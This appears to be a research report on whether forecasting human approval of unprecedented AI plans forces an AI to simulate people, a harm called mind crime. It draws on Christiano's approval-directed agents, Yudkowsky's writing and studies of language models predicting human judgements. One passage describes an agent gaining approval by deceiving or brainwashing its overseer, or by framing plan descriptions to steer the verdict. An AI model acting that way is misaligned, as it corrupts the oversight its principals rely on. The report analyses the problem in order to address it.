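# Does predicting human approval of unprecedented AI plans require emulating human minds?

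## What is the claim, and where does it come from?

AI alignment is, roughly, the study of how to build advanced machine intelligence so that running it turns out well (Yudkowsky, 2015, *AI alignment*). Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and coined much of the field's early vocabulary. Some proposals in the field would have an AI choose its actions by forecasting what people would think of them. This report examines an argument that forecasting this well enough for a superhuman AI would create simulated people, whom the AI may then wrong by using them and switching them off.

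Approval here means a person's favourable verdict on a plan or its outcome, given under stated conditions. Most software doesn't need to predict approval, because the user can look at the output and keep it or throw it away. That fails when a system makes thousands of decisions a minute, because nobody has time to look, and when a plan can't be undone, because the verdict comes too late. The designers could instead write down a goal for the system to pursue, but people are bad at writing down everything they care about, and a system with a slightly wrong goal may have no reason to correct it. The remaining option is for the system to estimate beforehand what the person would say. Any system that does this is an approval predictor, including an email program that guesses whether you would want a message sent.

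### Hugh and Arthur

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later led work on language models at OpenAI, stated the idea most clearly in 2014. His essay *Approval directed agents*, on Arbital, imagines a human called Hugh and an AI called Arthur. Arthur estimates the rating, from 0 to 1, that Hugh would give each available action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. In symbols, Arthur picks the action a with the largest E[R(a)], where R(a) is Hugh's rating and the expectation is over Arthur's uncertainty about that rating. Christiano calls such a system approval-directed and calls Hugh its overseer, though an overseer can also be a group.

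Hugh's ratings are hypothetical, so one Hugh can oversee many Arthurs without actually rating anything. The imagined Hugh can also take longer over each decision than would be practical for a real person, and he can have assistants, computers and hindsight. He can rate even tiny decisions, such as a chess program's choice of which line to explore next, as well as its final move. Christiano thinks rating such small decisions could make the whole system much smarter than Hugh, even though Arthur never makes a choice that looks bad to Hugh.

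Christiano uses the example of a bridge to show why the word "expected" matters. Arthur gives the bridge a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting has 0.01, so Arthur drives across despite the risk. Suppose instead that Hugh would give 0 to a crossing that ends in collapse, 1 to a safe crossing, and 0.995 to waiting when there was no need. Crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, but waiting now has slightly more than 0.995, so Arthur waits. An approval predictor therefore has to predict how strongly Hugh would object as well as whether he would.

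Christiano considered several ways Arthur could estimate Hugh's approval. If Arthur had a system that could assign a probability to any sentence, he could use it to predict how Hugh would rate an action if Hugh understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. If Arthur had only a program that learns from examples, Hugh would rate some actions and Arthur would learn to predict the other ratings. Christiano was less comfortable with that version and would not have wanted to use it where the stakes were high. He also suggested that in high-stakes settings Hugh should sometimes make Arthur consult him even when Arthur already knows the answer. Arthur would then also consult Hugh in some cases where he wrongly thinks he knows.

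So the procedure specifies what Arthur has to estimate but not how. He could use a table of averages, if the averages were good enough, or a neural network, or a simulation of Hugh sitting at a desk for a few simulated hours. Christiano's essay doesn't require the simulation, but the argument examined here claims that for some plans Arthur would have to simulate Hugh.

### Mind crime

Mind crime is moral harm that takes place inside a computation. Yudkowsky's introductory page on the subject, Arbital's *Mindcrime*, describes an AI that tries to predict a person called Fred by testing thousands or millions of hypotheses about him, each of which is a small program that behaves as Fred might. If the programs are detailed enough, some may be conscious, and if Fred might be unhappy, some of them may be unhappy too. When new evidence about Fred comes in, the AI stops running the programs that fit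 it badly. The programs don't have to be Fred, or even human, for this to be wrong, as long as they are conscious.

Most worries about AI concern what the system does to the outside world. Alignment Forum contributors point out in their definition of the term that this harm would happen even if the system stayed contained and behaved perfectly. The harm would also have no natural limit, since an AI could run many versions of each living person.

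The literature is imprecise about what makes a program a person. Phil Goetz, commenting on the main Arbital page, correctly complained that Yudkowsky goes back and forth between "sentient" (able to feel) and "sapient" (roughly, intelligent). These are different properties, and rules based on them would protect different programs. Below, "person" means a program with whatever property makes mistreating it wrong. Which property that is remains an open question.

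Yudkowsky raised the worry in *Nonperson Predicates* (2008), before it had a name. He considered an AI that lives among humans and looks for the most accurate explanation of what they do and say. Drawing on the history of astronomy, he suggested that the most accurate model of a person may be a simulation detailed enough to be a person itself. Such a model would say it was conscious, for much the same reasons as the original. An AI that tested trillions of these models and discarded the wrong ones would in effect have killed trillions of people.

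Yudkowsky expected readers to dismiss this and answered two likely objections. The first is that an AI clever enough to build such models will also know to avoid building them. He replied that nobody knows this, and that a fairly young AI might make a sentient model of its own programmers before it understood what it had done. The second is that the models will contain abstractions, and that abstractions cannot be conscious. He replied that an element labeled "abstract" is still a working part of the computation, and that the whole may still be sentient. These replies show only that nobody had a good reason to be confident that the models would not be people. That is a weaker claim than saying they would be, but it is probably all he needed. He asked for a "nonperson predicate", a test that could certify a program as definitely not a person, and admitted that he had no useful one.

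The term "mind crime" comes from *Superintelligence* (2014) by Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford. EA Forum's *Mind crime* cites pages 125 and 126. Yudkowsky later used the term on Arbital, a website that was meant to succeed Wikipedia and closed in 2017, where his main page on the subject is *Mindcrime*. The LessWrong team's *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence* dates Arbital's alignment writing to around 2015 to 2017, and the page's parent article is dated 26 March 2015.

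In 2008 the simulated people were a by-product of an AI's curiosity about its surroundings. On Arbital, Yudkowsky adds that several proposals for making AI safe would explicitly call for detailed models of humans. He names extrapolated volition, his own earlier idea that an AI should do what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer, and imitation-based agents, which copy what a human would do. He does not name approval-directed agents in that sentence, but he mentions them twice further down. He warns that an approval-based agent might do enormous harm while it was still working out how to avoid mind crime, and he suggests limiting the damage by putting a happy person at the centre of the approval-directed agent. Evidently he thought such an agent might contain a simulated person like Hugh.

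Yudkowsky also wrote on that page that nobody outside MIRI and FHI ever talked about the problem. Ryan Carey objected in the comments that utilitarians did, and so did Christiano. The remark is out of date in any case, because Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, now discusses mind crime as part of what people might owe to digital minds.

### A drug that saves memories

The rest of this report uses one example. An AI tasked with reducing the harms of old age finds a treatment that completely stops memory loss. People who take it keep their memories but care less about their past. A man of eighty can describe his wedding in detail but has little desire to do so.

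Several people have some claim to a say in this. The man at seventy has to decide whether to start. The same man at eighty may be content with the result, though his contentment would be partly an effect of the drug. His wife and children have to live with him. A medical regulator decides whether anyone can have the treatment, and if it became routine, the public would have a stake in how it changed old age. An approval-directed agent predicts the verdict of whichever of these its designers have made the overseer.

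Earlier judgements don't settle what that verdict would be. People have said yes to drugs that slow forgetting, and many accept medicines that dull strong feelings. People have also grieved over relatives who lost interest in the family. But nobody has had to weigh a perfect memory against caring about what is in it. Two approval predictors could match every verdict on record and still disagree about this treatment. One might forecast approval because it learned that people want cures for dementia, while the other might forecast refusal because it learned that people resist drugs that change what they love. We couldn't tell from the record which of them is right. This is a mild case, since anyone can understand the treatment once they have heard it described, whereas a superhuman AI might propose things that take a week to explain.

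### The five steps

Put Christiano's procedure together with Yudkowsky's worry and the argument goes like this.

1. A safe AI must forecast whether people would approve of its plans. This looks plausible because a powerful system will act too fast, or too irreversibly, for people to judge each plan after the fact. Yudkowsky himself might deny that it holds for every useful AI, since one of his own ideas, the "behaviorist genie" in the index Arbital's *By Editor*, is an advanced AI that its makers forbid to model minds in much detail.

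2. The plans of a superhuman AI lie outside anything people have judged. It seems to follow from the reason for wanting such an AI, which is that it will think of things people have not. Someone who likes Christiano's idea of rating very small decisions could deny it, because a plan that resembles nothing before it may consist of steps that are each quite ordinary.

3. Statistical predictors fail there. Such a learned predictor gets its skill from past human judgements or human text, and the two forecasts about the memory drug show how past cases can leave a new one undecided (the technical name for a gap between the cases a system learned from and the cases it meets is distribution shift). Christiano is the natural person to deny this step: in the comments on the Arbital page he expects an AI to be able to predict Yudkowsky's opinions even on which computations count as mind crime, and Yudkowsky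 replies that the two of them have very different intuitions about how far learning from examples will go on deep philosophical questions.

4. Only a model that works like the person gets the answer right. If Hugh's verdict on a strange plan comes out of his own particular thoughts and feelings about it, then a system that goes through something like those thoughts and feelings has an obvious advantage, and the extreme case is an emulation, which reproduces the workings of a mind or brain in detail. Anyone can deny it who believes that an efficient model would handle a whole spread of possible Hughs at once as a probability distribution and never run a particular one, a possibility that Yudkowsky grants on Arbital without finding it reassuring.

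5. Such a model may itself be a person, so running it may wrong someone. The step appeals to people who think that a mind is a matter of what a system does and not of what it is made of. An anonymous reader of the 2008 post resisted it on two counts, doubting that anyone can know whether a computation could be conscious and asking what is cruel about painlessly deleting a being that would otherwise never have existed.

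The argument needs all five of these steps to hold. If someone gave each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier steps hold, the whole argument would have about a 33% chance (0.8 to the fifth power). That is still a high probability for a harm that could involve trillions of victims.

It also matters which step of the argument is false. If step 5 is false, an AI might still have to emulate Hugh, which would take a lot of computation but would hurt nobody. If step 4 is false, there is some less troubling way to forecast his verdict on the memory drug that also takes less computation, and the practical task is to find it. If step 3 is false, the ordinary learned predictor already provides such a way. Yudkowsky's reply to Christiano complicates this last case, because he thought that a predictor trained by brute force on his own answers "might easily involve simulating trillions of Eliezer-models."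 On that view, a learned predictor could do well on a novel plan because training had turned it into a person-like model, without anyone intending to build one.

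## Which approval has to be predicted: a quick rating, a considered verdict or a lifetime's reflection?

Step 1 is the claim that a safe AI must predict whether people would approve of its plans. How hard that is depends on which approval the designers mean. A man of seventy might give three different verdicts on the memory treatment, welcoming it when he first hears of it, refusing it after an afternoon's thought, and being glad of it at eighty.

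We can write a person's verdict as A(p, d, t, h), where p is the plan, d is the description he gets, t is the time he has to think, and h is the help he has, such as advisers, computers or hindsight. A designer who asks only for "approval" has specified only p, and the prediction task isn't well defined until someone also specifies d, t and h. The description alone can determine the verdict. For example, "a pill that stops memory loss" and "a pill that makes old people care less about their past" could both be true of the same treatment, and an AI that could choose between them could often control whether the person approves.

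### From a snap rating to ideal reflection

The easiest approval to predict is a quick rating, given after a short description and a few seconds' thought, with no help. A learned predictor can train on plenty of these, and anyone can check its forecast by asking the man. But the rating isn't worth much. He may hear "completely stops memory loss", think of his mother's last years, and say yes before he gets to the part about caring less.

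Christiano wanted a more considered judgment. In his Arbital essay, Arthur has to predict what Hugh would say after "a few hours" of thought. Hypothetical thinking could last much longer, but long thinking can change the thinker. Christiano worried that he might come to care less about the real world, or become convinced that he was living in a simulation. A few hours is close enough to ordinary life that his values and beliefs shouldn't drift far, and the outcome is easier to predict because there is less time for unanticipated lines of thought. The most innocuous version he suggested was "a few hours of sitting at my desk under completely normal conditions". Designers who later want a wiser overseer can extend the conditions in small steps, with help from the AI assistants they have by then.

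With an afternoon to think, the man can read the trial results, phone his daughter, and ask himself what a memory is for if he no longer cares about it. His considered verdict is harder to predict than his first reaction, but a researcher could still find it out by giving him the afternoon.

The designers could instead ask for his verdict after he has lived with the outcome. This has some appeal because, as the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert found in their research on affective forecasting, people often overestimate how strongly and for how long an event will affect them. If the man at seventy dreads losing interest in his wedding, the loss may hardly trouble him at eighty. A perfect emulation of him at seventy would make the same mistake. The AI could probably predict his later verdict better from data on patients who had already taken the drug than from any model of the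 man as he is now.

The later verdict is a problem because the drug helped to produce it. Steven Byrnes (2026) discusses this kind of problem in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, following an argument by another alignment researcher, Abram Demski. An agent that wants a good evaluation from a human can get one by deceiving or brainwashing him. If the agent instead scores its plans by the human's present judgement, brainwashing gets a low score, because he doesn't now want to be brainwashed. The memory treatment is a mild case of the same problem. If the man at eighty is the judge, the treatment gets credit for having removed his objection to it. That is a good reason to show the man at seventy what treated people say and leave the verdict with him.

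Ideal reflection is the hardest target to predict. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had grown up together for longer. In his easy case, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it has a diamond in it, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says Fred's "volition" is therefore for box B, despite his decision to take A. He then supposes that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks what Fred would want the code of a safe AI to look like. Fred would need years of education to answer, and different possible Freds would probably write different AIs.

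Yudkowsky uses the word "distance" for how hard it would be to explain such a conclusion to the person as he is now. At short distance he readily agrees once he hears it, at medium distance he needs a long education first, and at long distance he finds it incomprehensible. If the man at seventy has merely misread the dosage, his corrected verdict is a short distance away. It is a different sort of question whether he would still want to care about his own past after many lifetimes of thinking about what a past is worth, because thinking for that long might itself loosen his attachment to his wedding day. The ideal judge might then approve of the drug partly because he had come to resemble someone who takes it.

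The online essay *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* similarly compares a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know how a mathematical game ends. Knowledge seems to change what people want as well as how they pursue it. As a precaution, Yudkowsky would trust a distant "no" more than a distant "yes". If our remote future selves would probably place a huge value on cheesecake for reasons we can't grasp, he thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but is probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecake we have. By the same rule, the AI should give little weight to a remote endorsement of the memory treatment and a lot to a remote warning against it.

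In 2004 Yudkowsky wanted an AI to have this goal from the start. Arbital's later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* proposes it only for an extremely advanced AI whose designers are extremely confident that they can align it on complicated targets. So the hardest version of the forecasting problem arises late in the project, and step 1 doesn't require anyone to solve it earlier.

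### Targets that refer to a simulated person

A living person could give a quick rating, a verdict after an afternoon's thought or a verdict at eighty after a lifetime's reflection, even if nobody ever asks for them. Nobody will ever think for a thousand years, so the designers can't get the verdict of ideal reflection from a person and have to specify it in some other way. The obvious way is to refer to a computation.

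Yudkowsky leaves the central process as "something complicated" that might start from a full readout of a person's brain or an approximate model of their mind. Christiano (2012) tried to be exact in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. "Indirect normativity" is Bostrom's term for describing what is good by describing how to find out what is good. In Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, the value U(w) of a possible world w is how good a person would judge w to be after an idealised process of reflection. Christiano's formal version puts a particular person in an imaginary box with a computer to help her. It represents her by the simplest mathematical model that fits a record of her inputs and outputs. Christiano thought this was the first precisely stated goal that would not obviously lead to something terrible if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he didn't think it solved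 the problem of controlling AI.

With this target, the correct forecast is by definition whatever a simulated person would output, but that doesn't mean the AI has to run the simulation. You can be sure that the product of two enormous even numbers is even without multiplying them. In the essay on approval, Christiano considers a system that assigns probabilities to statements of the form "algorithm A returns output y on input x". Such a system could estimate what the simulated person would conclude without running her. Step 4 concerns how good that estimate would be, and the same question arises for the ordinary verdicts.

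### How much the forecast has to contain

The AI needs little information from the forecast. Whether to offer the memory treatment is a yes-or-no question, so the answer takes one bit. Picking the best of ten plans takes a little over three bits, and ranking all ten takes about 22. As the bridge example showed, the AI may also need to know how strongly Hugh would object, which adds a number for each plan. The forecast doesn't have to include Hugh's thoughts. If the man would refuse the treatment because of one moment at his wedding, the predictor has to predict the refusal but not the moment, since many different trains of thought lead to the same refusal.

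A crude rule is sometimes enough. Christiano expects even a fairly weak reasoner to learn that people tend to disapprove of actions that take control away from them. An AI with that rule would reject a plan to put the memory drug in the water supply, without having any view on memory. The rule is not much help in deciding whether to offer the drug to people who are free to refuse it.

A defender of step 4 can correctly reply that short answers sometimes take long computations. Whether White can force a win from a given chess position is also a yes-or-no question, and answering it may take an enormous search. The small output therefore shows only that a shortcut may exist. But it does count against the assumption that a forecast of a verdict must contain a rich mental life because the verdict comes from one.

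### People who disagree with themselves

Even the easier targets are not fully definite, because the same person may answer the same question differently on different occasions. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people six dilemmas in which an agent could sacrifice one person to save five, and had them rate the act on a seven-point scale twice, six to eight days apart. On the average dilemma, 49% changed their rating and 14% crossed from one side of the scale to the other. The share who crossed ranged from 8% to 20% across dilemmas, and more than half of the participants crossed on at least one.

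The third round, with 241 of the same people, suggests that most of these changes didn't come from thinking the dilemmas over. Those who had changed a judgement once were more likely to change it again, and less than a fifth of the changes came from people who reported changing their minds through thought or discussion. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong accept that measurement error may explain part of the result, since people may not take a made-up dilemma in an online survey very seriously.

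Choices about kidney patients show the same thing in a setting closer to a real policy. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney, and repeated some of the questions over ten sessions in two weeks. Answers were about 99% stable for easy cases and, in the second of the two studies, 86–88% stable for controversial ones. Both samples were small. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger version, in which 404 people took part in three to five sessions and changed their answer to a repeated case 6–20% of the time, more often when the case contained more trade-offs. The memory treatment is a trade-off between two things people value highly, so verdicts on it are probably at least this unstable, though nobody has measured them.

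Variation in a person's answers limits how accurately any predictor can forecast them. Suppose a man says yes to a question on 90% of the days you might ask him, and no information available to the predictor distinguishes the yes days from the no days. The best forecast is always "yes", which is right 90% of the time. A perfect emulation that runs once does worse, because it says yes 90% of the time independently of the man's answer that day. The two therefore agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%.

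The 14% of judgements that changed sides in a week give a rough idea of the limit in practice. If we treat each rating as a yes or no, and the person's second answer as what a perfect copy would have said, the copy is right about 86% of the time. The best possible forecast is right between 86% and 92% of the time, depending on how evenly the wavering is spread across people. An AI could match that forecast by running the emulation many times and taking the majority verdict, but if step 5 is correct, each run is another person it may be wronging.

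An emulation could beat the limit if it started from a scan of the man's brain at the moment of the question, which would capture his mood and his bad night's sleep. But it would then predict only the verdict he would give at that moment, and nobody should decide on an irreversible treatment on that basis. Christiano's rule avoids some of this trouble because Arthur needs only Hugh's expected rating, which is an average over Hugh's good and bad days. That average can be definite even when no single verdict is, and a learned predictor is well suited to estimating averages.

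The instability also affects trained predictors. Keswani and colleagues trained one model on each person's own kidney choices, and its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least consistent group than for the most consistent one. The gap was 5 points for a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's choices together, though that model did worse overall. For the least consistent people, a model trained on one session also tended to get worse with time. Keswani and colleagues then ask whether the AI should follow a person's earlier or later preference when it changes. Some participants came to rely more on whichever factor mattered most to them. They may have been tired, or they may have worked out what they thought, and we can't tell which from their choices alone. If the man accepts the memory treatment on Monday and refuses it on Thursday, predicting Friday's answer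 more accurately doesn't settle which answer should count.

The psychologist Paul Slovic's more radical explanation was that people often have no stored preference to report and construct one while answering. In his experiments with Sarah Lichtenstein, people would choose one of two bets and then put a higher price on the other. Landy, Lemli and colleagues, in *Moral preference reversals*, reported six studies with 719 people in which the act that people judged more moral could also depend on how the researchers asked. So d should include the format of the question as well as its wording. The man might rank the memory treatment above an ordinary dementia drug when he sees them side by side, but rate it lower when he sees each alone.

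This could support step 4. If people construct a verdict while answering, perhaps only a system that goes through the same process can predict it. But the reversals follow a pattern, which is how psychologists can produce them on purpose, and a learned predictor can pick up a pattern.

### Plans the overseer can't inspect or understand

Byrnes is sceptical of iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), a family of methods Christiano developed for building approval-directed agents. He thinks the underlying idea may still be worth saving, and he takes from Demski two difficulties that any version of it faces.

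The AI needs a learned substitute for the overseer partly because it considers so many plans. A person going about his day considers several plans a second, or millions a year, so an AI that did many person-years of useful work would probably need billions or trillions of evaluations. Nobody could hire enough people to make them. People might not even be able to inspect one plan, because the AI would represent it in terms of its own inscrutable model of the world. This argument supports step 1 better than the speed of the AI's actions does, because it covers every plan the AI considers as well as the few it carries out.

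The same numbers make emulation look impractical as a general method. If each of a trillion evaluations took a simulated Hugh three hours, the AI would have to simulate about 340 million years of his time. It could save emulation for a few finalists, but a method that needs less computation would have to choose them. That method would face the question Byrnes raises about the learned substitute and leaves open, which is what happens when it departs from what the real overseer would say.

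The other difficulty is that the overseer may have no view to predict. Byrnes imagines an AI working on futuristic nanotechnology that considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". The current supervisor has no idea what that means, so an imitation of him can't evaluate it, however accurate the imitation is. A perfect emulation of Hugh would spend its few simulated hours on the phrase and report that it didn't understand. That would predict Hugh's response correctly, but Arthur would learn nothing from it about whether to go ahead. For such a plan, the right answer is that Hugh wouldn't understand it, and a very simple predictor could forecast that, so step 4 is wrong to assume that only a person-like model can reach the right answer.

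To get a more useful verdict, the designers have to change d, t or h, which gives them a harder target. They can have the AI explain the plan in simpler terms, but then the AI's choice of terms may shape the verdict. They can imagine Hugh after ten years of study, but then they face Yudkowsky's problem of whether the educated Fred still speaks for the original one. A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested rewarding the AI for explanations that the simulated human understands well enough to repeat the experiments. The commenter argued that the AI must have built its strange concept out of other concepts, some of which should be closer to things Hugh knows. If the concept turns out to be nonsense, Hugh should reject the plan. This might work for many plans, but it assumes that every good plan has an explanation short enough for Hugh to follow.

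Byrnes uses an example of human pride. Alex admires Hugh, who prizes honesty, and would love to have his approval. Alex could probably get it by tricking Hugh into thinking him honest. But as soon as Alex thinks of the trick, he imagines Hugh being appalled, so he tends to drop the idea. The imagined Hugh judges plans while Alex is still making them, as an approval-directed agent's model of its overseer would. Byrnes takes this as evidence that the arrangement is compatible with powerful general intelligence, because human brains already do something like it.

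Another commenter objected that people have the same trouble with work that others can't judge, so humans don't prove that the trouble is solvable. Byrnes answered that he meant something narrower. A string theorist might behave in ways that he imagines Jesus or a cartoon character would approve of, though neither could evaluate string theory. The commenter then asked what would correct the imagined approval if it drifted away from what was good. Byrnes replied that he had no plan for aligning AI and was studying the human case to see how it works.

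The string theorist case does suggest a way to divide the forecast. Hugh can disapprove of an AI that hides a drug's side effects from patients even if he doesn't understand the chemistry, and an approval predictor could learn that from ordinary cases of people hiding things. But the present Hugh has no opinion on whether the chemistry is a good idea, so there is none to forecast.

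## How well do learned predictors forecast reactions to things nobody has judged before?

Hugh can form a view of the memory treatment once someone has described it to him, so there is a reaction to forecast. According to Step 3, a learned predictor will forecast it badly because nothing in its training determines what his view will be. How far that is true depends on the kind of novelty. A survey question can be new and still resemble thousands of old ones, while a familiar-looking case can have one changed word that reverses its meaning. A plan can also rank first in a very long list because the predictor misjudged it.

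Nearly all the relevant experiments use large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict the next word. That text contains many expressions of approval and disapproval, so a model learns something about how people judge things even if nobody set out to teach it that.

### New experiments of a familiar kind

In most survey experiments, some participants read a message, others read something else or nothing, and everyone answers the same question. The effect of the message is the difference between the groups' average answers. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) collected 70 survey experiments from the United States, all with nationally representative samples and plans registered before data collection. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the experimental materials, had it simulate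 how representative samples of Americans would answer, and calculated effects from the simulated answers as they would from real ones. Across 476 effects and 105,165 real participants, the simulated and actual effects had a correlation of 0.85, where 1 is a perfect linear match and 0 is no linear relation. Human forecasters did no better.

GPT-4's training data might have included the results, so the published version of the study, *Large language models can predict results* (Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026), looked separately at experiments that nobody had published or posted online when that data ended. The correlation stayed high. However, GPT-4 put the effects at around twice their real size, according to Steve Bickley of the School of Economics and Finance at Queensland University of Technology. The German newspaper taz reports in *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft* that human forecasters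 exaggerate in the same way.

Subtracting one group from the other makes this task easier, because if the model is too positive about everybody, the error appears in both groups and cancels. GPT-4's skill at predicting which message will move people more therefore doesn't make it good at predicting how many people will say yes. Its forecasts could help someone choose between two leaflets about the memory treatment, but a regulator who wants to know whether a tenth or half of patients would refuse it couldn't rely on them.

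Accuracy also drops when the experiments get more complicated. On 15 megastudies (very large studies that compare many interventions at once), Ashokkumar and colleagues found lower correlations, though still about as high as those of pooled expert forecasters. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, forecast 276 field experiments from the economics literature with 78% accuracy. Their system had most trouble with experiments on ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas, which an approval predictor would often have to judge. *The AI interviewer* cites a replication of 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where the effect of one thing depends on another. The memory treatment involves an interaction, since how much a perfect memory is worth presumably depends on how much the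 person cares about what is in it.

Some tests use questions that didn't exist when the model was trained. TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT isn't just predicting words anymore* reports a study in which GPT-4 wrote two personality questionnaires, one based on a psychiatric manual and one on an astrology textbook, and estimated the average answer to each question. The researchers then gave the questionnaires to 600 people. The estimates correlated with the real averages at 0.71 for the psychiatric questions and 0.85 for the astrological ones. GPT-4 couldn't have seen the answers beforehand, but people have long answered questions about their own personalities, and GPT-4 had written these ones itself.

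The widest test of transfer to new tasks comes from Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They fine-tuned (further trained) Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on data from 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 people had made more than 10 million choices, and called the result Centaur. They trained it on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the other 10%, giving it each person's earlier choices and scoring the probability it gave to the next one. If we convert their scores to geometric average probabilities, Centaur gave about 64% to the choice the person made, compared with 56% for unmodified Llama and 57% for the specialised models that psychologists had built for particular experiments.

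Binz and colleagues then tested Centaur on changed experiments. Its training data included a decision task with a story about spaceships travelling to planets in search of treasure. In a version with magic carpets, which Centaur had never seen, it assigned a probability of 60% to people's actual choices, compared with 53% for Llama and 54% for the specialised model. In a gambling task with three options, Centaur reached 66%, Llama 54% and the specialised model 38%. The nearest examples in Centaur's training data had either two options or more than three. On logical reasoning, which the team had deliberately kept out of the training data, Centaur reached 19% and Llama 15%. These last figures can't be compared with the others because the tasks ask for different kinds of answer, but the fine-tuning still helped.

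Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) found something similar for surveys in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*. They fine-tuned a fairly small model on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments. On studies absent from the training data, its predictions were 26% closer to the distribution of human answers than those of the model before fine-tuning, and 13% closer than those of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

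Learned predictors carry over a good deal to new messages and new stories, and to a lesser extent to new subjects, so step 3 can't mean that they only work on cases they have already seen. But the same kind of thing is at stake in all the tests. For example, a person choosing between magic carpets wants the same things as a person choosing between spaceships.

### Predicting one person instead of the average

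An approval-directed agent whose overseer is Hugh has to predict Hugh, and a good forecast of the average American may not be enough. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tests predictions of individuals. An AI system interviewed 1,052 American adults by voice for about two hours each, starting with their life stories. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a standard survey of American attitudes, took a personality test, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5, a recent Anthropic model, read a participant's interview and had to answer the survey as that person would.

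Always guessing the sample's most common answer gets 59.3% of the survey questions right, and participants' own answers two weeks apart agreed 79.5% of the time. Simulations given only facts such as a person's age, race and politics got 60.4%, barely better than guessing the most common answer. Simulations given the person's interview got 69.4%, and adding their answers to other survey questions raised this to 72.8%, about two thirds of the way from 59.3% to 79.5%. This is an impressive result, although the best possible forecast could do better than 79.5%.

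The interviews contained the answers, in passing, to about one in ten survey questions, and gave the model some basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten more. A man who has told an interviewer how he cared for his forgetful mother has said a lot about how he might see the memory treatment, but probably nothing about whether he would give up his attachment to the past to avoid ending up like her.

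The interviews didn't help predict behaviour in the economic games, where people share money with strangers or trust them with it. On a scale from 0 to 1, simulations with the interview and survey answers had an average error of 0.29. Predicting the average choice for everyone gives 0.28, and people's own repeat choices differed by 0.21. The simulated players stayed too close to whatever would earn the most money. Park and colleagues suggest that an interview may reveal the values people express without showing how those values affect their behaviour when money is at stake. This matters less for an approval predictor, since a verdict is closer to a survey answer than to a choice about money. It matters more if the designers want the verdict of someone who has to live with the result.

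Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, got much worse results for individuals. Their "digital twins" were language models given a person's answers to more than 500 questions. An earlier test of the same kind of twin, *Twin-2K-500* (2025), reported about 72% accuracy, or 88% of the rate at which people repeated their own answers. Peng and colleagues invited the original participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods. The twins' accuracy was 0.748, on a measure where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.629 for random answers, 0.734 for the model with no information about the person, and 0.746 for a model given 14 demographic facts. The 500 answers therefore added almost nothing beyond what the demographic facts provided. The earlier test compared its twins with random answers but not with a model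 given only demographic facts, which is probably one reason its results looked so encouraging.

The average correlation between people and their twins was about 0.20. Peng and colleagues calculated it across people for each question, so it measures whether the people who liked something more than others did had twins who liked it more than other twins did. This makes it hard to compare with most earlier work, which calculated the correlation across questions, where a model can do well just by knowing which things are popular. Correlation across questions is more relevant when the overseer is the public and the AI needs to know whether the memory treatment would be more popular than the alternatives, while correlation across people is more relevant when the overseer is one seventy-year-old man and the AI needs to know whether he is among those who would refuse it.

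The twins weren't especially good at predicting even average answers. Their mean answers were about a third of a standard deviation from the human ones, roughly the error you'd get from averaging ten people's answers. They also accepted hiring algorithms more readily than their human counterparts and found online advertising less intrusive. A predictor with this bias would forecast approval too readily for plans that hand things over to machines, and an AI might propose many such plans.

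The most useful finding for step 3 concerns default options. People tend to stick with whatever option a form has already selected for them, as a famous experiment demonstrates. The twins showed a strong default effect in that experiment but none in a new one that tested the same tendency. Peng and colleagues think the model had picked up the published result from its training text. If so, it had learned what people do in that experiment without learning the general tendency. That's what step 3 predicts, though the evidence comes from one pair of studies.

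Park and colleagues' simulations, which were given interview and survey answers, captured individual differences better. They agreed with the real person 73% of the time and with a generic simulation 64% of the time. Better models may explain part of the difference between the studies, but Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and their best correlation from any setup was 0.232. The questions probably explain more, because the General Social Survey covers politics, religion and family, and people's views on those subjects tend to be related. Whether someone would share a particular article online is less closely tied to their other characteristics. Reactions to the memory treatment might resemble either kind of answer.

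### Familiar words, changed meaning

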